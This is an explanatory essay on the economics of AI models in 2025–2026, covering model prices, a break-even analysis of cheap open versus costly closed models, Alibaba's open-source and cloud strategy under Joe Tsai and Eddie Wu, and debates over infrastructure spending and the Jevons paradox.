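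Openness also depends on what the owner continues to allow. The committees' report says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Amazon lets anyone run and modify Ergo for free, but companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need Amazon's permission to sell it as a service, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Such terms limit the competition between hosts that pushes prices towards cost.

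### What happened to the price of the best models

List prices in 2026 did not behave like commodity prices. Nagle and Yue recorded the price of OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists the prices of 67 models on OpenRouter on 19 June 2026. The December prices come from *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, by the software developer Adam Bien.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
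|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | December 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | $1.20 | $4.10 |
| Ergo (open) | December 2026 | $1 | $3 |

OpenAI charged three times as much for GPT-5.5's output as for GPT-5's, in a year when open models were improving quickly. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by a fifth between the two versions in the table, but Opus 5.5's output still costs nearly seven times as much as Ergo's. The ratio between o1 and R1 was 27, so competition from open models may have restrained prices at the top, though it has not made them equal.

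The price of any fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of matching the best models of 2023 fell roughly a thousandfold. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed about the same, because they kept moving to better models.

Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. A company that publishes its model's weights can raise prices only so far, because customers can switch to another host that runs the same model.

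### When a cheap model is the better buy

Amazon's software engineering test helps explain why customers might pay more for a closed model. Ergo completed about 65% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed about 85%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 a task, which Amazon said was a tenth of the cost of Opus. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

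Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit with Ergo and 10 with Opus, and each failure costs the customer a further *F* units in repairs, delay or lost business. Ergo fails 35% of the time and Opus 15%, so Ergo is cheaper overall when:

1 + 0.35*F* < 10 + 0.15*F*

0.20*F* < 9

*F* < 45

At $1.41 a unit, the two models break even when a failure costs about $63.

| Cost of a failure | Expected cost per task with Ergo | Expected cost per task with Opus 5.5 |
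|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.91 | $15.60 |
| $63 | $23.46 | $23.55 |
| $500 | $176.41 | $89.10 |

A developer who wants a rough prototype should use Ergo, because a failure may waste only ten dollars' worth of time. If faulty code would take an engineer a day to find and fix, a company should pay for Opus. The tenfold difference in price hardly matters in that case, because failures account for most of the cost with either model.

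The break-even cost of a failure is the difference in the models' costs per attempt divided by the difference in their success rates. If two models succeed equally often, the cheaper one is the better buy however much a failure costs, and customers can treat them as a commodity. Success rates were roughly equal on DeepSWE, where Ergo did slightly better than Opus. On Amazon's very long tasks, Opus's success rate was 40 percentage points higher. If each model's cost per attempt stayed the same, Opus would be the better buy there once a failure cost more than about 23 units, or $32.

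Much also depends on how easily the customer can spot a failure. If an automatic test catches every mistake at no cost, the customer can run Ergo again when it fails. Two independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time at an average cost of 1.35 units, which is a higher success rate than Opus at a lower cost. In practice, retrying helps less than this because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Without such a test, somebody has to review every result, which The Rundown AI warns could reduce Ergo's savings.

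Pass rates leave out some differences that customers notice. Bien gave both models the same job, turning a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Both finished in under four minutes, and Ergo's run cost between $0.21 and $0.35 while Opus's cost $1.04. Opus produced 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, followed the requested format more closely and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought these differences were worth three to five times the price, even on a job both models could do.

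The line between work that open models can do and work that needs the best closed models keeps moving. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated tasks. In another Interconnects essay, he wrote that a task becomes far cheaper once a freely licensed model can do it, but that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". On this view, each use of AI tends to become a commodity in time, while frontier companies earn their money from uses that have not yet become one.

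## Where the money went: Alibaba, the US labs and spending on computing

Tsai concluded that money should move from computing infrastructure to applications. His own company, Alibaba, is a good test of this because it invests in both.

### How a cloud company earns money from free models

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Models and computing are complements, so a company that rents out computers gains when models are free.

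Tsai based his case for full-stack companies on this when he spoke in Dubai in February 2026. "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business," he said, according to Alibaba, and customers were paying to train and run their models on its machines.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had made the same case to investors a year earlier, a week after Tsai's first Dubai talk. A J.P. Morgan analyst asked him whether DeepSeek's free model had shifted profits from models to computing power. Wu replied that the differences between models were narrowing, including those between open and closed ones, and that this helped Alibaba because all of them need a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and the cloud to the power grid. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025) includes his answer in Chinese, in which he also said that the "commoditisation" (商品化)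 of intelligence would probably benefit cloud networks most, a remark the interpreter left out.

Alibaba's chief executive used the word that Tsai avoided, and he welcomed the prospect. But a free model doesn't guarantee its maker any cloud revenue. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing for it.

### The holiday rush and the goal of AGI

Alibaba responded to DeepSeek by trying to catch up, as Tsai described in June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. When Alibaba's engineers read DeepSeek's papers, they asked, "Holy cow, how come we have fallen behind?", according to TechNode. The heads of engineering cancelled the Lunar New Year holiday, which began in late January, and told everyone to stay and sleep in the office. Alibaba launched its answer within a few weeks, and Tsai called it "very, quite competitive", according to The Star's *Alibaba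 staff worked through holiday after DeepSeek breakthrough*.

So when Tsai spoke in Dubai and played down the race for the smartest model, his engineers had just given up their holiday to stay in that race. Their work is compatible with his argument, because a company can want a good model without wanting the best one. Wu's plans are harder to reconcile with it.

On 20 February 2025, Wu told investors that Alibaba's "first and foremost goal" was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do 80% of what people can do. His first reason was that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so an industry that could do most human work might become the largest. His second was that existing uses of AI, such as search and content creation, had appeared only because models had become more intelligent, so further advances would create more uses.

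Wu's second reason conflicts with Tsai's expectation that capital would follow applications rather than the pursuit of intelligence, because Wu thought that applications depend on that pursuit. Tsai could answer that Alibaba does not pursue intelligence "in a vacuum", since it has shops, maps and office software in which to use it. That is fair, but Google, Meta and Microsoft could give the same answer.

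Wu also said Alibaba would invest over the next three years in infrastructure, in models and new applications, and in the use of AI in its existing businesses (*Scale Up AI Investments in Three Areas Over the Next Three Years*, 2025). Four days later, Alibaba pledged more than $50 billion for infrastructure over three years, as Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) reported. This is the RMB 380 billion plan that Tsai defended in Singapore, and it exceeded Alibaba's total spending on cloud and AI infrastructure in the previous ten years.

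### Open source in speeches, closed weights at the top

Alibaba has never opened all of its models. In the same week of February 2025, it promoted Qwen2.5-Max as its "latest proprietary large language model" in *Alibaba's Core Businesses Reignite Growth* (2025). It released several closed models in spring 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in the Taipei Times, counted the April model as its third closed release and reported fears that China's retreat from open source had begun. She saw a commercial motive, since open release brings prestige but does not pay for training, and a company that charges for its best model can escape the price war among Chinese developers.

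Alibaba then reversed course for a few months. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it had released this way, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

On 7 October, Tsai again argued for open source, telling founders and investors in Turin that it was "the only way to go" if Europe wanted technological independence, according to Constantin's *Alibaba's Joe Tsai says open source is Europe's only way to AI independence* (2026). He compared Chinese developers to a leading university that admits students from all over the world and gives them financial aid, according to 澎湃新闻's *蔡崇信：中国公司在AI上坚定开源，提升知识工作者生产力是最确定的应用场景* (2026). IT之家's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026) reports that he said the closed American laboratories had stopped writing papers because they did not want to share.

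On 3 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Tsai said there was a consensus that only open source can spread AI widely. Yicai's *蔡崇信最新发声* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Alibaba had openly released more than 470 Qwen models and that people had downloaded them over 4 billion times.

Thirteen days later, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

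Alibaba's decision not to give Qwen4-Max away suggests that it thinks the smartest model is worth something. Yet it does not seem to be protecting a technical lead, because the model came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and the open Kimi K3.1 beat it easily on one coding test. Alibaba doesn't charge a high price for the model either. Its output costs less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 5.5's and only slightly more than that of the open model GLM-5.2.

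A likelier explanation is that Alibaba wants to be the only host of Qwen4-Max. Closed weights keep out rival hosts, which wouldn't have to recover the cost of training the model. Wu hinted at this reasoning in March 2026, when he said stronger models make the company's paid model services "more attractive and compelling" to customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*.

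Alibaba's best reply is that it still gives away most of what Tsai said people would need. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that the company plans to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, and Tsai predicted in 2025 that smaller models would proliferate. On the narrower reading of his Dubai remark, he never objected to a closed model that serves a practical purpose, so Alibaba has not contradicted it. Keeping a model closed is harder to reconcile with his speeches in Turin and Wuzhen, where he presented openness as a matter of principle. The closed model's size did not prevent Alibaba from opening it either, since Qwen3.8-Max, which the company opened in August, also has 2.4 trillion parameters.

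### Which part of Alibaba makes money

The figures below show where Alibaba's AI money came from and where it went in the quarter that ended in September 2026. They are from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Profit here means adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out some costs.

| Part of Alibaba | Revenue (RMB billion) | Growth in a year | Profit or loss (RMB billion) |
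|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 197.2 | 2% | 38.9 |
| AI cloud and computing | 61.0 | 53% | 8.8 |
| AI labs and applications | 4.4 | 51% | −10.5 |

Alibaba's models and applications lost more than its computing business earned. The company reports its model laboratory together with the Qwen consumer and office apps, so outsiders can't tell how much each lost. But it attributed the larger loss partly to the cost of inference for the Qwen app. A free app can therefore lose more money as its audience grows.

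An investor who followed Tsai's advice in 2025 would have hoped for roughly the opposite. The applications may make money later, as many of Alibaba's earlier businesses did. So far, though, the cloud business has gained the most from cheap models. Its growth rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2024 to 36% a year later and 53% in the latest quarter.

The growth required heavy capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). Wu had expected to spread the three-year plan fairly evenly, which works out at about RMB 32 billion a quarter. Alibaba's total capital expenditure was RMB 67.8 billion in the June quarter of 2026 and RMB 50.5 billion in the September quarter, together equal to 31% of the whole plan. Some of the increase came from more expensive chip components rather than more computing. After investment, Alibaba paid out RMB 34.5 billion more cash than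 it took in during the September quarter.

Wu has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and he expects positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. But after the United States announced new controls on chip exports on 16 November 2026, he said that cloud revenue might grow by only 30% to 45% the following year, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). He also warned that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, along with its capital expenditure, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects to get most of its additional AI computing after 2027 from T-Head, its own chip business. If Alibaba does spend less on infrastructure, the cause will be a shortage of chips, whereas Tsai had expected there to be too little reason to buy them.

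### Tsai's change of mind about a bubble

Tsai became more critical of American spending soon after the first Dubai talk. At an HSBC investment conference in Hong Kong on 25 March 2025, he said the figures astounded him. He mentioned Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and said, "I don't think that's entirely necessary." He worried most that developers were building data centres "on spec", without a contract from any large customer. "I start to see the beginning of some kind of bubble," he said (Meyer, 2025, *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments*).

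In February 2026 he said that "there is no bubble". He estimated that the largest companies were by then each spending $120 billion to $150 billion a year, about twice as much as when he had called their spending crazy.

Tsai did not say in Dubai why he had changed his mind, but his reasons for the spending suggest an explanation. He said that people still believed in the scaling law. He also said that much of the new computing would go to inference, because models give better answers when they compute for longer, and models that produce images and video need a great many chips. He did not expect these trends to reverse. Khan's *There is no AI bubble, Alibaba Group chairman says* quotes his summary: "People are investing, anticipating future demand."

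He had said almost the same thing in Hong Kong, where he worried that people were "investing ahead of the demand". By 2026 he saw this as a reason not to worry, because his forecast of demand had changed and perhaps also because Alibaba had itself become one of the investors. He was also talking about slightly different investors. In 2025 Tsai was most worried about property developers with no tenants, while in 2026 he was talking about cloud and model companies that use the machines themselves. He still saw no clear return on the money, and said he would hate to be the finance chief of one of these companies, who has to explain the return to investors and cannot.

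In June 2026, back at VivaTech, Tsai no longer claimed to know where the money would end up. Ye (2026), in *'We're all in'*, reported that Alibaba would invest in chips, cloud, models and applications together because it was too early to tell which would earn the most. But Tsai doubted that companies selling only models would keep the value they seemed to be gaining. In Turin he urged Europe to invest seriously in computing infrastructure so that it could train and run open models at home, although he had once expected open models to draw money away from infrastructure.

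### The American replies and the Jevons paradox

Within days of the market fall in January 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote on X that the Jevons paradox had struck again. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Nadella expected the use of AI to soar in the same way as it became more efficient, "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". He accepted that AI would become a commodity but drew the opposite conclusion from Tsai about computing.

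The paradox occurs only if people respond strongly enough to the lower cost. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips to produce a million answers a day, and better engineering cuts the computing needed for each answer to a tenth.

| Answers per day after the saving | Chips needed | Change in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | falls by 90% |
| 5 million | 500 | falls by half |
| 10 million | 1,000 | none |
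| 30 million | 3,000 | triples |

With a tenfold saving, demand for chips rises only if use grows more than tenfold. So the paradox is possible but not guaranteed. The OpenRouter studies can't settle the matter, because they don't measure how much worldwide AI use grows when all AI gets cheaper.

Other executives gave reasons to expect the use of computing to grow even if models became more efficient. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised R1 but wrote that having more computing power mattered more than ever to his company's mission. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that heavy spending on infrastructure would probably be a strategic advantage, though he said it was too early to be sure. He pointed out that extra computing can help a trained model give better answers. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that reasoning models and agents required about a hundred times as much computation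 as the industry had expected a year before. If he was right, the amount of computing per answer in the example could rise as well as fall.

Marc Benioff, the head of the business software company Salesforce, agreed with Tsai. He wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had managed without Nvidia supercomputers, that models had become commodities, and that the real value was in data. Each of these men described a future that would benefit his own company. Salesforce sells applications and stores its customers' data, Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computing. Alibaba also rents out computing, which makes Tsai's early doubts about infrastructure more surprising than anything Benioff or Huang said.

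The early evidence from Alibaba supported Nadella's view. Wu told investors on 20 February 2025 that inference demand had exploded since the Lunar New Year and made up 60% to 70% of new demand. Three days earlier, *DeepSeek R1 来了*, from S&P's ratings business in China (2025), had predicted that cheap open models would increase demand for Chinese data centres. By June, the Chinese analysts 任 and 喻 (2025) had described, in *AIDC 研究报告 2025*, a Jevons cycle in which DeepSeek's efficiency lowered costs and set off a surge in demand for computing.

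### Spending and its results by the end of 2026

Spending on infrastructure did not fall. The estimates below cover different groups of companies, so they are not directly comparable, but all are far above what Tsai expected. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest clouds.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai, February 2026 | Each large company | $60–80 billion | $120–150 billion |
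| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | $396 billion | $539 billion |
| Bank of America | AI investment worldwide | – | $641 billion |
| Tsai, October 2026 | All US hyperscalers | – | about $1 trillion |

Khan reported both banks' forecasts, and the Goldman Sachs figure for 2025 follows from the 36% growth the bank expected. Tsai's $1 trillion estimate is rough, but even the lowest total for 2026 is higher than the $300 billion to $480 billion a year his 2025 remarks implied.

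This shows that the forecast was clearly wrong, but it does not prove that the Jevons paradox is at work. Companies were also spending to train larger models, keep up with one another and prepare for demand they only hoped for. The paradox concerns actual use, and Alibaba's cloud revenue is better evidence of that than construction budgets are.

The suppliers of computing have done very well. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, when DeepSeek frightened its shareholders, according to Dolphin Research's *Nvidia (Minutes)* (2025). Xinhua reported in November 2026 that quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, nearly three times as much.

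Investors also put a very high value on Anthropic, which sells closed models. It raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. Five months earlier, Tsai had warned only that pure model companies might lose their value over time. The successful flotation does not refute that, but it is strong evidence against the idea that closed models were already close to worthless.

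It is still unclear whether all this spending was wise, and investors became less sure of it in the autumn. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending and what it would earn, which is close to Tsai's point about finance chiefs. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. When Alibaba announced that its cloud revenue had grown by more than half, its shares had fallen about 43% since the start of the year.
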